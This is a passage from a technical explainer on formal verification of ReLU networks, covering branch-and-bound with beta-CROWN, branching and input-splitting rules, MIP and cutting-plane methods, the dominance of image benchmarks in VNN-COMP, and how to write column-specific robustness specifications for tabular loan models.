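Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, the sign of every ReLU input is fixed in each remaining case. The network is then linear within each case, and the case covers the part of the box that satisfies a list of linear conditions. The minimum of a linear function under linear conditions can be computed exactly, and beta-CROWN reaches it with the best multipliers. If the minimum is positive, the case is proved, and if it is negative, the minimising point is a counterexample. Given enough time, the search therefore always ends with an answer, so it is complete for ReLU networks.

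The multipliers are necessary for this. Suppose the verifier splits z₁ in the example and then z₂. With the best betas, the bounds are 0.3, 2.3, 0.3 and 2.3, so all four cases close. With β = 0, two of the four stay at −0.7, and no neurons are left to split. This is why plain CROWN with branch-and-bound is incomplete.

Some combinations of signs cannot occur. If the network had a third neuron with input z₃ = x₁ − 0.1, no applicant could satisfy z₁ < 0, z₂ < 0 and z₃ ≥ 0. Since z₁ + z₂ = 4x₁, the first two conditions require x₁ < 0, but the third requires x₁ ≥ 0.1. Multipliers of β, β and 4β then add 0.4β to the bound at every point of the box. The bound grows without limit as β grows, and the verifier can close the empty case once it is positive.

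With k unstable neurons there are up to 2ᵏ cases, or about a million for k = 20 and about 10¹⁵ for k = 50. The lender's network, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, could have up to 200 unstable neurons. Fewer combinations can occur when the input has few features. Each neuron in the first hidden layer divides a two-feature box along a straight line, and 100 lines cut a square into at most 5,051 pieces, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations for 100 neurons. With eight features the limit is about 200 billion pieces, which is still far too many to list, so a verifier has to close most cases long before it has split every neuron.

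Branch-and-bound usually finishes these proofs. Wang and colleagues ran their method on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 problems for each and a limit of one hour per problem. On the Base network, the search created 208,018 branches and took 118 seconds on average, and 3% of the problems timed out. On the Deep network, it needed only 41 branches and 5.7 seconds, and no problems timed out. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to the running time, which depends much more on how many neurons are unstable and how close the margin comes to zero.

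Bounds must be fast to compute because the search needs so many of them. An older verifier based on linear programming averaged 1,021 branches in 2,368 seconds on the Base network and timed out on 36% of the problems. With the same rule for choosing neurons, beta-CROWN averaged 509,609 branches in 226 seconds, or more than 2,000 per second. The older verifier ran on a CPU and beta-CROWN on a GPU, so the difference reflects hardware as well as method. But running on a GPU is one of the main advantages of bound propagation, since the GPU can perform the same calculation on tens of thousands of cases at once.

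If the search runs out of time, the smallest lower bound among all current cases is still a valid lower bound for the whole box, and it is often much tighter than the initial bound.

### Choosing the neuron

In the example, the unsplit bound is loose by 0.5 entirely because of the upper line of z₂ at the point (0.5, −1), and splitting z₂ removes that line. Splitting z₁ doesn't help because z₁ is 0 at that point, so both cases still include it.

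Trying every neuron in a large network would take too much computation, so verifiers use branching heuristics to estimate how much each split would help. BaBSR, a widely used heuristic, quickly estimates how much splitting each neuron would raise the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the few best candidates from BaBSR, computes actual bounds for both cases of each split, and picks the best candidate. On the Base network, FSB cut the average number of branches from 509,609 to 208,018 and the time from 226 to 118 seconds. On the Deep network, it cut the branches from 205 to 41 but saved less than half a second, since computing bounds for the candidates also takes time.

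MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, the list of settings for running the verifier from MATLAB, describes BaBSR as fast but less accurate and FSB as slow but most accurate. The default is a variant called kfsb, which lies between them and considers three candidates. It scores each split by the worse of its two cases. In the example, z₂ scores 0.3 and z₁ at best −0.2, so looking one step ahead would find the right neuron.

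### Splitting the inputs

A verifier can also leave the neurons alone and cut the box. Cutting the example at x₁ = 0 gives two smaller boxes. In the right half, where x₁ lies between 0 and 1, both z₁ and z₂ lie between −1 and 3 instead of −3 and 3. The upper line for z₂ becomes 0.75z₂ + 0.75, and with a slope of 0.75 for the lower line of z₁ the bound is

m(x) ≥ 1.5x₂ + 1.55

which is at least 0.05 in that half. In the left half both inputs lie between −3 and 1, and the same calculation with slopes of 0.25 gives 1.05. Both numbers are positive, so one cut is enough. No betas are needed, because each half is an ordinary box and the formula for the minimum applies to it directly. The cut narrowed the ranges of both neurons, whereas a neuron split removes the error of one.

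The choice of which edge of the input box to cut also matters, and Li and colleagues describe two rules for it. The "naive" rule cuts the longest edge. The "smart" rule multiplies each edge's length by the absolute value of that input's coefficient in the current linear bound and cuts the edge with the largest product. They generally prefer the smart rule but warn that it does not always help.

The two-feature network is one of the exceptions, because the smart rule needs three cuts where one cut of x₁ would be enough. The current bound is x₂ + 0.8, in which x₁ has a coefficient of 0, so the rule cuts x₂. The lower half, with x₂ between −1 and 0, then has a bound of −0.1. Two more cuts of x₂ raise the bound to −0.03 and then 0.006. The coefficient of x₁ is 0 only because the errors of the two lines cancel, so it doesn't reflect that cutting x₁ would tighten both lines.

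Input splitting is impractical for images with thousands of inputs. Halving each of eight features once produces 256 boxes, but halving each of the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image once would produce about 10⁹²⁴. Each split also does little, because a single input accounts for only a small part of the bound and of any neuron's range. Splitting neurons avoids this problem because each neuron combines the effects of many inputs.

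The developers turn on input splitting in their own settings for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have five inputs, but they do not state a number of inputs below which they recommend it. The MATLAB interface leaves it off by default. Li and colleagues use it as the standard method for control problems, where a system's state is often only a few numbers. In a table, only the columns that can move count. A column that the lender holds fixed has an edge of length zero, so neither rule will cut it. A table with 60 fixed one-hot inputs and four movable numeric columns therefore counts as having four inputs.

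Cuts can also run at an angle to the axes. In the example, splitting z₂ divides the square along the line x₂ = 2x₁. In *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, Hjort and Rezine (2026) develop a method that splits the input space along arbitrary planes. This may suit tables where the difficulty lies in a combination of columns, such as debt relative to income, but a slanted cut leaves a region that is no longer a box, which makes the bounds harder to compute.

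### The order in which the verifier works

Splitting takes the most computation of any step, so alpha-beta-CROWN normally does it last, after an attack has failed to find a counterexample and a first round of linear bounds has failed to prove the property. The attack is projected gradient descent, which moves any point that leaves the input box back inside it. When splitting starts, the verifier reuses the neuron bounds it has already computed. During input splitting, it can also attack the smaller boxes, where a counterexample may be easier to find.

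In a MathWorks demonstration, an attack and plain CROWN bounds settled 17 of 20 images without any splitting. The test used a digit classifier and a radius of 0.01, and it produced 13 counterexamples and four proofs. Only the three undecided images would have gone on to branch-and-bound.

### Mixed integer programming for small networks

Another exact method writes the whole network as a mixed integer program (MIP), an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. Its output y then has to satisfy

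y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

With a = 1 these conditions force y = z, and with a = 0 they force y = 0, so they describe the ReLU exactly. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, they describe the triangle that linear programming verifiers use. A general solver such as Gurobi runs its own branch-and-bound on these variables. Tighter limits l and u shrink the triangle and speed up the search.

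*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) notes that such solvers take exponential time in the worst case and often fail to give bounds in reasonable time. They are useful for small networks. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the alpha-beta-CROWN team reports combining a MIP with bounds from alpha-CROWN for "smaller networks". In the notes published with their code for *β-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) recommend that users with small fully connected networks tighten the bounds of each inner neuron with a MIP, then run beta-CROWN with branch-and-bound on the tightened problem.

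This advice comes from tests on four fully connected networks for MNIST digits. On the smallest, with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, plain CROWN certified 16.0% of 1,000 images as correct and robust, in under a second per image. The combined method certified 69.9%, taking an average of 102 seconds per image. The true figure can't exceed 84.2%, because the remaining images were misclassified or had a known counterexample. On the largest network, with eight layers of 200 neurons, the certified share rose from 25.9% to 73.5%, against an upper limit of 91.1%.

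These are the paper's closest results to a tabular classifier. Exact methods multiplied the number of certificates by about three or four, but they left between 13% and 20% of the images undecided on networks that are tiny by current standards. The networks have 784 inputs, too many for input splitting, which would be an option for a narrow table.

### Cutting planes

A MIP solver owes much of its strength to cutting planes, or cuts: extra linear inequalities that every real input satisfies but that exclude some of the impossible points allowed by the relaxation. In the two-feature network, the joint constraint on the two neurons,

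ReLU(z₂) − ReLU(z₁) ≤ 2

is such a cut, and it gives a bound of 0.3 without any split.

GCP-CROWN, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), adds general cuts to bound propagation. Each cut gets a nonnegative multiplier that works like beta and that gradient ascent can tune. A MIP solver searches for cuts on the CPU while branch-and-bound runs on the GPU, so its cuts can help even if the solver would never finish the problem alone. GCP-CROWN was the first method to solve all of oval20, a set of CIFAR-10 problems. On the harder oval21 set, it verified twice as many problems as the best tool in the 2021 competition.

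Generating cuts with a MIP solver becomes too slow for large networks. BICCOS, by Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), takes its cuts from the branch-and-bound search instead. Suppose the verifier has proved a case in which ten neurons have fixed signs. No counterexample has that combination of signs, so a cut can exclude it in the rest of the search. Such a cut is weak because it excludes only one in 1,024 combinations of the ten signs. BICCOS therefore scores how much each neuron contributed to the proof and tries to drop those that hardly mattered. If three signs are enough for the proof, the cut excludes one combination in eight. BICCOS also grows several search trees to collect more cuts, and can find hundreds of useful ones in a single run.

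Cuts are probably helpful but not necessary for a network with a few dozen unstable neurons. They help most when the search tree would otherwise grow too large to finish.

### Activations other than ReLU

Sigmoid and tanh functions have no kink to split at, and their graphs are still curved on both sides of a split. GenBaB, the part of the verifier that Shi and colleagues built for such functions, can split a neuron's range at any point. For example, splitting a sigmoid neuron's range of 0 to 2 at 1 reduces the greatest distance between its upper and lower bounding lines from about 0.05 to about 0.01.

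GenBaB looks for the point to split a neuron's range that leaves the smallest total area between the lower and upper lines on both sides, because the middle is often not the best place. It finds these points before verification starts, for a grid of possible ranges, and stores them in a table. During the search it looks up the nearest entry, which takes almost no time. It chooses which neuron to split with a heuristic that reuses the existing linear bounds to estimate the bound after each possible split.

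The gains are largest for strongly curved functions. On a network with four layers of 100 neurons and sine activations, GenBaB raised the share of verified problems from 4% to 60%. But the bounding lines never become exact, however often the verifier splits, so it is no longer guaranteed to reach an answer after finitely many neuron splits. MathWorks therefore calls the method complete only for networks whose nonlinearities are all piecewise linear, such as ReLU. ReLU is the better choice for a user who wants definite answers and has no strong reason to prefer tanh.

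### Clip-and-Verify

The search produces linear inequalities, which the verifier discarded after one use until 2025. Clip-and-Verify, by Zhou and colleagues, reuses them to shrink the problem. One such inequality comes from the bound on the margin. In the example, the bound x₂ + 0.8 is positive wherever x₂ is above −0.8, so that part of the box is already proved. A counterexample could exist only where x₂ is between −1 and −0.8, which is a tenth of the box. In this strip z₂ lies between −1.2 and 3, the lines are tighter, and a new round of bound propagation gives a lower bound of about 0.014 on the margin. Because this is positive, the record is verified without any splits.

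The other source is the condition that comes with each neuron split. In the unhelpful case z₁ < 0, the feature x₁ must be below 0.5, because x₂ is at least −1. This limits z₂ to at most 2 and raises the bound from −0.2 to 0.3. When z₁ ≥ 0, the bound rises only to −0.1, so that case needs another split. Clip-and-Verify can use the inequalities to trim the box or to tighten the limits of individual neurons, and it works with both input splitting and neuron splitting.

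The verifier's team told Kaulen and colleagues that the method cuts both problem size and total running time by over 50% when verifying neural Lyapunov functions, which prove that a controlled system settles into a stable state. Like small tables, these problems have few inputs, but their networks compute quantities for control instead of classifying, so the saving on tabular classifiers could be larger or smaller.

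### Settings for a small tabular network

The developers' settings for ACAS Xu are a sensible starting point for a ReLU network with a few movable columns. These settings differ from the MATLAB interface's defaults in several ways.

| Setting | Default | ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|
| What to split | Unstable neurons | Inputs |
| Rule for the split | kfsb, three candidates | Longest edge, then the smart rule after 20 seconds |
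| Bounds during input splitting | Depends on the chosen algorithm | CROWN, then alpha-CROWN after 20 seconds |
| Cases per batch | 64 | 1,000 |
| Attack | Before the bounds, 64 restarts | After the bounds, 10,000 restarts |

The ACAS Xu settings rely on speed because, with so small a network, many rough bounds on many small boxes tend to be a better use of time than a few carefully tuned ones. The verifier switches to the tuned bounds only for problems the rough ones leave unsolved. Running the attack late is less obviously right for a lender. Applicants near the boundary between approval and refusal often have counterexamples, and an attack on a small network finds most of them almost at once, so the default order, which runs the attack first, is safer. The 10,000 restarts take little time in either order.

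When several dozen columns can vary, it is better to start by splitting neurons with kfsb and using a MIP to tighten the bounds on the inner neurons. The MATLAB interface lists no MIP option, so this requires the original Python program and a solver. The team uses Gurobi under licence. By default, CTRAIN's *abCROWN*, a research group's wrapper for the verifier, allows 600 seconds per record and gives the MIP solver 28 processor cores. That time limit is reasonable for a sample of 100 records but not for a table of 45,000, which would take most of a year if every record used the full ten minutes.

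Between these two situations, with perhaps ten to thirty movable columns, the quickest way to decide is to run both kinds of splitting on the same few dozen records and compare timeouts. This comparison is safe because the settings affect only the running time and the number of unknowns, not which specifications are true.

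## The case for image benchmarks, and how they came to dominate

Image recognition is the largest group of benchmarks in the field's main competition, though it falls short of a majority. Ladner and colleagues list 30 benchmarks for VNN-COMP 2026, with 3,618 instances in all. An instance is one network with one specification and one time limit. Sorted by what the networks are for, the benchmarks fall into these groups:

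| Application | Benchmarks | Instances | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising images or objects in them | 11 | 1,186 | 784 to 150,528 (one has 2) |
| Controlling aircraft, cars and other systems | 7 | 488 | 2 to 6 where listed |
| Artificial or altered problems that test verifiers | 4 | 312 | 2 to about 12,000 |
| Classifying sentences (safeNLP) | 1 | 1,080 | 30 |
| Databases and video streaming (NN4Sys) | 1 | 194 | 1 to 308 |
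| Classifying malware | 1 | 150 | about 4,000 |
| Running a power grid | 1 | 69 | 22 to 402 |
| Predicting wear in aircraft parts (Collins RUL) | 1 | 62 | 400 to 800 |
| Generating images | 1 | 21 | 5 |
| Unclear | 2 | 56 | 1.2 million for one, not listed for the other |

The organisers describe only 23 of the 30 benchmarks. Five of the others have a name or listed application that makes their purpose fairly clear. Every benchmark in a track is scored equally, so the ten image recognition benchmarks in the regular track account for about 42% of its points. SafeNLP has nearly a third of that track's instances but only about 4% of its points.

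None of the 23 described benchmarks uses a table of census, credit, patient or network traffic records, and nothing in the names or listed applications of the other seven suggests that they do. SafeNLP is the closest in shape, with networks that have 30 numeric inputs, one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and two output classes, much as a lender's network might. But the 30 numbers are a language model's encoding of a sentence, so no single input has its own meaning or unit. The inputs in Collins RUL are sensor readings over a window of time, and some of its specifications let 2 to 16 of them vary by 5% to 40%. Part of NN4Sys estimates how many rows a database query will return. Collins RUL and NN4Sys both predict a quantity instead of a class.

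### What researchers test verifiers on

Images dominate research papers more than they dominate the competition. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, note that local robustness benchmarks are most often classifiers trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10. König (2025) repeats this in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) tests its new search method only on these two datasets and calls them standard benchmarks.

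König and colleagues collected 79 networks from earlier verification work, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10. They looked only for image classifiers, so the collection gives no idea of how many tabular networks researchers have verified. They then ran eight complete verifiers with default settings, as a newcomer would, and allowed an hour per problem. At a radius of 0.012, the three that use a GPU gave these results on ReLU networks:

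| Verifier | MNIST problems settled (of 2,500) | CIFAR-10 problems settled (of 2,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-CROWN | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 2,332 |

Different verifiers did best on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Part of the reason is that BaDNB failed on many MNIST networks because of unsupported network structures or other technical problems. The two datasets also tested different abilities. Together, the three verifiers settled 2,308 MNIST problems, 2,180 of them with proofs. They settled 2,364 CIFAR-10 problems, but only 102 with proofs and the rest with counterexamples. A high score on the CIFAR-10 problems is therefore little evidence that a verifier is good at proving properties.

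König and colleagues conclude that the leading verifiers complement one another. Beta-CROWN settled the most MNIST problems, but MN-BaB or BaDNB also settled nearly all of them. Among the verifiers that run on a CPU, Neurify settled 915 CIFAR-10 problems and VeriNet settled 841, with a limit of one hour per problem. Running both for half an hour each per problem settled 963. The gain is modest, but it took no extra computing time, so a user whose verifier leaves many records unknown has some reason to try a second one before raising the time limit. The tests used an older version of beta-CROWN, and the current one may behave differently.

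### From aircraft to handwritten digits

One of the first standard benchmarks, the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, did not use images. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced the exact verifier of that name, took these networks as its case study and handled networks ten times larger than earlier methods could analyse. Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks has 300 neurons and five inputs, which describe the state of two aircraft, including their relative position and heading. Each network also has five outputs, one score per advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

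The ACAS Xu specifications are quite different from local robustness. Brix, Müller and colleagues give an example in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*. When another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not rate a strong left or a strong right turn as the worst option. Someone who understood collision avoidance had to write this requirement and choose a range for each input in its own unit. A specification for a loan table would need the same kind of work. The original ten properties are still in the competition, as 186 instances. Some originally took days to check, but in 2026 each instance had a limit of 116 seconds.

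Most later work pursued a question from image recognition that predated *Reluplex*. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data, so the fault was not specific to one training run. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the errors to the largely linear behaviour of networks and gave a quick way to produce such images. Adding them to the training data lowered a network's error on MNIST.

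Attacks of this kind cannot show that no harmful change exists within a given radius, which requires a proof. Researchers could use verifiers built for aircraft networks for this without altering them much. *DeepSafe* (2017) notes that researchers had already used Reluplex both on ACAS Xu and to evaluate methods of finding and resisting adversarial changes.

Image benchmarks already dominated when VNN-COMP began in 2020. According to the notes published with that year's benchmarks, most were image classifiers, primarily for MNIST, and ACAS Xu was the exception. Brix and colleagues count five benchmarks that year, four of them on MNIST or CIFAR-10. For 2022, the organizers again expected ACAS Xu, MNIST and CIFAR classifiers and invited other proposals. Six of the 12 benchmarks that year tested the robustness of image classifiers, and another covered image segmentation.

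Image recognition's share of the benchmarks has fallen from four in five in 2020 to seven in 12 in 2022 and 11 in 30 in 2026. The newer benchmarks came from control, power grids, databases and language, but there is still none for tabular data. Old benchmarks also tend to stay in use. Sixteen of the 30 in 2026 have a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names, and the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks were reused from 2022, according to their proposers.

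### The argument for images

The best technical argument for images is that all the inputs have the same unit and range, so one radius suits every pixel. König and colleagues could therefore test nine radii, from 0.004 to 0.04, across all 79 networks without making separate choices for individual pixels.

Small changes to pixels also don't change the correct label. If nobody can see the difference between two pictures of a 7, a network that labels them differently has made a mistake. Any counterexample within a small radius is therefore an error, and no expert has to check it. This is less certain for loan applications, where a small rise in debt can be a good reason to refuse.

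This advantage holds only for small, unstructured changes, which some benchmark proposers consider too narrow even for images. The Marabou team's benchmark uses digits that a second network has slanted, because researchers have studied realistic shifts less than artificial ones. MetaRoom tests whether a classifier recognises indoor objects when the camera moves, but only by around a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Such small movements suggest that realistic changes are hard to certify for images too.

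König and colleagues give two practical reasons for studying image classifiers: many such networks are publicly available, and many verifiers support them off the shelf. Shared networks also make results comparable. König and colleagues complain that without them, researchers tend to create benchmarks for their own method, and that researchers have claimed several different methods are the best without comparing them directly. A private loan table would make this worse, because other teams could not rerun the test. The public credit and census tables avoid that problem, so comparability is more a reason to use shared data than a reason to use images.

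Supporters can add that images are a severe test, because the effects of many small changes add up. Suppose the coefficients of a linear function average 0.1 in size and the radius is 2/255. The output can change by about 2.4 with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, but only by about 0.006 with eight inputs. A verifier that can handle thousands of inputs should therefore handle eight easily, at least at the same radius and with coefficients of the same size. The competition's organisers have also deliberately encouraged larger networks. According to Brix and colleagues, the largest network grew from 855,600 parameters in 2020 to 138 million in 2022, which they see as a way to promote scalability.

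Size is only one source of difficulty, though. Brix and colleagues list relatively small networks with only weak regularisation, meaning that little in the training restrained their weights, as a remaining challenge. Such networks need very precise bounds and can still be intractable. A lender who trained a small network without considering verification may well have one of these. Tabular radii can also be much larger than 2/255, as the ACAS Xu ranges are, which reduces the advantage of having few inputs.

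The last argument is that the method works the same way whatever the numbers represent. König and colleagues note that most verification tasks can be translated into local robustness queries, so they expect their findings to apply broadly. The translation is mathematically sound, but it only shows that a verifier can accept these tasks as input. Experiments are needed to determine how quickly and how often it finishes, and in their own experiments the ranking changed between two sets of small images.

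### Other models for tables

Another likely reason verified tabular networks are so rare is that tree ensembles, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees, have long been among the most accurate methods for ordinary tabular data. A decision tree puts a record through a series of threshold tests, such as whether income is above 30,000, until it reaches a leaf that holds a score. An ensemble adds up the scores of many trees. Each test looks at one column in its own unit, so the data doesn't have to be standardised first.

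Tree ensembles also have their own verifiers. A tree's output is constant between thresholds and jumps at them, so gradient-based attacks have no useful slope to follow, and the methods described for ReLU networks do not carry over directly. A tree verifier works out which leaves the records in a box can reach. Suppose a box lets standardised income vary from 0.4 to 1.2, and an ensemble has two trees that both test whether income is above 0.6. When income is above 0.6, the first tree contributes 1.0 to the margin and the second −0.3. Otherwise, they contribute −0.5 and 0.8. Adding each tree's lowest score gives −0.8, which is too low to prove that the prediction holds. But no applicant can have an income both above and below 0.6, so the margin is either 0.7 or 0.3 and the prediction holds. With hundreds of trees, the number of combinations becomes very large, and exact verifiers use techniques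 such as mixed integer programming to rule out the impossible ones.

A bank that wants a certified loan model therefore has an alternative to verifying a neural network. This has probably reduced demand for tabular benchmarks in a competition devoted to neural networks, though this is an inference, since König and colleagues do not mention trees among their reasons for choosing images.

Neural networks have recently become competitive on tables, but in a form that is hard to verify. Tabular foundation models, which Verma and colleagues tested on data streams in 2026, are transformers pretrained on many tables. To classify a new record, such a model takes the user's labelled training rows and the record as one long input and predicts the record's class without updating its weights. In principle, a user could fix the training rows and let only the new record vary within a box, but the verifier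 would still have to bound every operation that combines the record with those rows, including many products and softmax functions.

Current benchmarks suggest that this is some way off. The 2026 competition includes two transformers for CIFAR-10 images, proposed by alpha-beta-CROWN's developers. They made the networks shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. One has two layers and the other three, with at most about 76,000 parameters each. They also replaced the usual layer normalisation with a simpler operation. Tabular foundation models typically have millions of parameters. Small fully connected networks are far easier to verify, but a team choosing a model for accuracy alone may prefer trees or a foundation model, so fewer people would need proofs about small networks. This too is an inference about motives.

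### Software that expects images

Some verification software is set up for images by default. One example is VERONA, a package that runs verifiers and attacks over a whole test set. In ada-verona's *How to guides*, the default experiment folder contains a directory of MNIST files called "images" and a directory of MNIST networks. This layout doesn't show a technical limit, since a user with a table of loans can use the package's scripts for custom datasets, one of which runs alpha-beta-CROWN.

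König and colleagues report a more serious case, in which Neurify accepts only two- or four-dimensional image inputs and most of the MNIST problems it left unsolved came from networks trained on three-dimensional ones. They also found that many verifiers support a limited range of networks, even when the files use the common ONNX format. Tabular networks should have fewer of these problems because they are usually plain stacks of fully connected layers. Brix and colleagues recommend that new developers support fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks first. Software conventions are therefore probably a minor cause of the gap, requiring perhaps an afternoon of reformatting from a tabular user.

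### How benchmarks shape the verifiers

The main objection to relying on images is that developers improve what the benchmarks measure. Brix and colleagues say that the competition permits tuning for each benchmark and that in practice teams also tune for individual networks. Someone who downloads a verifier for a loan model gets no such tuning. Some tools are so heavily optimised for one year's problems that Brix and colleagues think running them on another year's would not meaningfully measure progress.

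It is hard to say how much a verifier's success depends on tuning. NeuralSAT's developers told Ladner and colleagues that they do none. Their tool settled 2,637 regular instances in 2026, 527 fewer than alpha-beta-CROWN, although the organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples against it. An untuned verifier can evidently do well, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning because the two tools also use different methods.

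There is better evidence that verifier developers have neglected what the benchmarks left out. In *NN4SysBench*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) studied networks that operate databases and other computer systems. They found that these networks have characteristics that current verifiers barely support or do not account for, and they had to build a second version of their benchmark that existing tools could run. A learned database index, for example, normally consists of several small networks, the first of which chooses which to use next. Verifiers could not easily handle that choice, so for the competition's version the proposers trained one larger network instead.

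The specification language had a similar gap. Until 2026 the competition used VNN-LIB 1.0, which suited boxes around images well but could not express properties with linear arithmetic constraints, such as a rule that debt must stay below half of income. One aircraft taxiing benchmark had to relate outputs to inputs, so its network needed an extra connection that copied the inputs to the outputs. VNN-LIB 2.0 removes this restriction, and every benchmark in the regular track now has a version in the new language. Most of these are translations of older problems, so developers do not yet have much reason to support the new features well.

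Several benchmark proposers criticized shortcomings in earlier work. The safeNLP team points out that computer vision has had far more attention than language, and that the most common dataset in earlier language work was a collection of film reviews, with no clear link to safety. The proposers of cersyve, a control benchmark, object that most problems cover only small regions around data points or part of the input space. George Mason University's Relusplitter team finds that many existing benchmarks are so easy or so hard that they don't distinguish modern verifiers.

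The organisers answer that anyone may propose a benchmark. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, invited people to register with a tool, a benchmark or both, and since 2022 the competition has let companies propose problems without entering a verifier. Outsiders have contributed benchmarks, including the wear prediction problems from Collins Aerospace and the power grid problems from a group at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos.

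Insiders still propose a large share of the benchmarks. Alpha-beta-CROWN's team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 23 described benchmarks, and four of those seven involve recognising images. The developers who enter tools also vote on the benchmarks, and a benchmark needs votes from at least half of them to join the regular track. This rule could keep unfamiliar problems out, but it didn't in 2026, because every benchmark received at least one vote and the organisers scored them all. None of the 23 described benchmarks uses a table of records, so unless one of the seven undescribed benchmarks does, nobody proposed one that year.

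The organisers are right that people can propose tabular benchmarks, but that doesn't make existing results any more informative about tables. Proposing one also takes work, because VNN-COMP requires trained networks in ONNX format, specifications in VNN-LIB and a way of generating new instances from a random seed. The generator for an image benchmark can pick a random picture and apply the usual perturbation radius, whereas someone proposing a benchmark on loan applications would first have to decide how far the values in each column may change and which columns must change together.

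## The case for specifications written for tabular features

A uniform box lets each input change independently by up to the same amount. This is a reasonable first choice for pixels, but for a table it usually gives a region that contains impossible records and leaves out plausible changes. The alternative is to specify the permitted changes for each column, in the units of the data, and add the rules that real records satisfy.

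### What a radius of 0.1 means

In the training file of the Adult census data, the standard deviation is about 13.6 years for age and about $7,400 for capital gains. A standardised radius of 0.1 therefore lets age change by about 1.4 years and capital gains by about $740. These amounts reflect only how widely each column is spread, not a judgement that the two changes matter equally for a person's income class. Capital gains are especially awkward because more than nine in ten people reported none, and a few very large gains produce most of the standard deviation. For someone with no gains, the box runs from −$740 to $740, but negative values are impossible because the table records losses in a separate column.

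The meaning of a radius depends on how the features are scaled. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2023) rescales every column to run from 0 to 1. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) gives weekly working hours in the Adult dataset a range of 1 to 100. If that range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.1 is 9.9 hours. In standardised data it is about 1.2 hours. Two papers could therefore both report robustness at a radius of 0.1, even though one covered a change in hours about eight times as large as the other.

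The remedy is to choose a radius for each column in its own unit and then convert it. A radius of two years for age becomes 2/13.6, or about 0.15. Verifiers already accept separate limits for each input, so the hard part is choosing them. Biswas and Rajan suggest five years as an example of a small difference in age, which is nearly four times what a radius of 0.1 allows.

### Categories and whole numbers

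For simplicity, suppose that the lender's housing column has only two categories, own (1, 0) and rent (0, 1). A box of radius 0.1 around an owner contains infinitely many points, such as (0.9, 0.1) and (1.1, −0.1), that describe no applicant. For every radius below 1, the only real category in the box is the one the applicant already has. At a radius of 1, the box includes renters, but it also includes (0, 0) and (1, 1), which stand for someone with no housing and someone with both kinds.

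This can mislead in either direction. If the margin for approval is own − rent, its minimum over a box of radius 0.4 is 0.2, so the owner has a certificate. Yet the network refuses a renter who is identical in every other way. Now suppose that the margin is

ReLU(own − rent) + ReLU(rent − own) − 0.4

This network approves both owners and renters with a margin of 0.6. But the same box contains the point (0.6, 0.4), where the margin is −0.2, so the verifier reports a counterexample that no applicant could match.

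The simplest solution is to verify each category separately. The lender fixes the housing inputs at one valid vector, lets the numeric columns vary, and repeats this for the other categories. With five columns of ten categories each, there are 100,000 combinations. If only one category may change at a time, a single record needs 46 boxes, one for the original and 45 for the alternatives.

The SAT ReLU benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues avoids the list. It lets each input vary between 0 and 1 but adds a second output to the network, which is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. The specification then rejects any counterexample with a positive second output. For one input x between 0 and 1, this output can be x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 at both ends and positive in between. A one-hot column also needs a rule that its inputs add up to 1. The verifier then has one larger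 problem to solve instead of many small ones, but branch-and-bound still has to separate the categories, so this may not save any time.

Whole-number columns have a milder form of the problem. Ages in Adult are whole years, so an interval of 1.4 years on either side of 40 contains only the ages 39, 40 and 41. The verifier also covers fractional ages such as 39.5, which can only make the result a little more pessimistic. A radius of less than one unit is worse, because the interval then contains no other whole number. For example, a certificate that lets the number of dependants vary by 0.3 covers only the applicant's actual number of dependants, so it doesn't show that the classification would stay the same for a different family size.

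### Rules that connect columns

Some combinations of values are impossible even when each value is valid on its own. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) give an example from network traffic, where TCP flags, the control bits of the internet protocol TCP, can be set only in records that use TCP. They tested attacks on intrusion and phishing detection data and found that up to 82% of the adversarial records from leading attack methods broke such rules. A system that checks the rules could discard those records. In one experiment, enforcing the rules raised the model's accuracy under attack by 34%.

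A rule can also turn a failed verification into a certificate. For the lender's applicant with income 0.8 and debt −0.4, verification at a radius of 0.5 failed because of a counterexample at income 0.3 and debt 0.1. Suppose the lender decides that income and debt move together, so that their changes may differ by at most 0.3. Income minus debt starts at 1.2, so it must stay at or above 0.9. It is 0.2 at the counterexample, which breaks the rule. The margin is at least 0.3 throughout the part of the box that satisfies the rule, so the applicant gets a certificate.

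Linear bound propagation can use this rule in the same way that it uses the condition from a neuron split. Over this box, the linear lower bound on the margin is

income − 1.6 × debt − 0.54

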